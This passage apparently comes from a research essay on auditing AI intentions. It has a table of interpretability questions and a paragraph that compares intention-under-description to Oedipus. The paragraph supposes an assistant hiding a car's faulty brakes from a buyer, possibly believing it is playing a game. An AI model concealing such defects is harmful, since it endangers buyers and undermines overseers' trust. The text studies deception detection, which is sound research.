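| Which untested descriptions will the detector miss? | Sense, if it predicts better than wording does | Predictions made before the test |
| Will a habit learned under one description spread to other tasks? | Sense, if permission and likelihood don't explain it | Training on the same act under matched descriptions |
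| Did the model mean to deceive the buyer? | Sense | Swaps that change how it represents the act but not the facts |

The question about intention is the hardest to answer without sense-level findings. Oedipus meant to marry Jocasta but didn't mean to marry his mother, even though Jocasta was his mother. An assistant that hides a car's faulty brakes from a buyer might mean to win what it takes to be a game, without meaning to deceive anyone. The buyer is in equal danger either way, so an audit can find the assistant unsafe without settling what it meant to do. Its intention might matter more for fixing the assistant. Reminding it that the buyer is a real person who doesn't know about the brakes could help if it thought it was playing a game, but make no difference if it meant to deceive.
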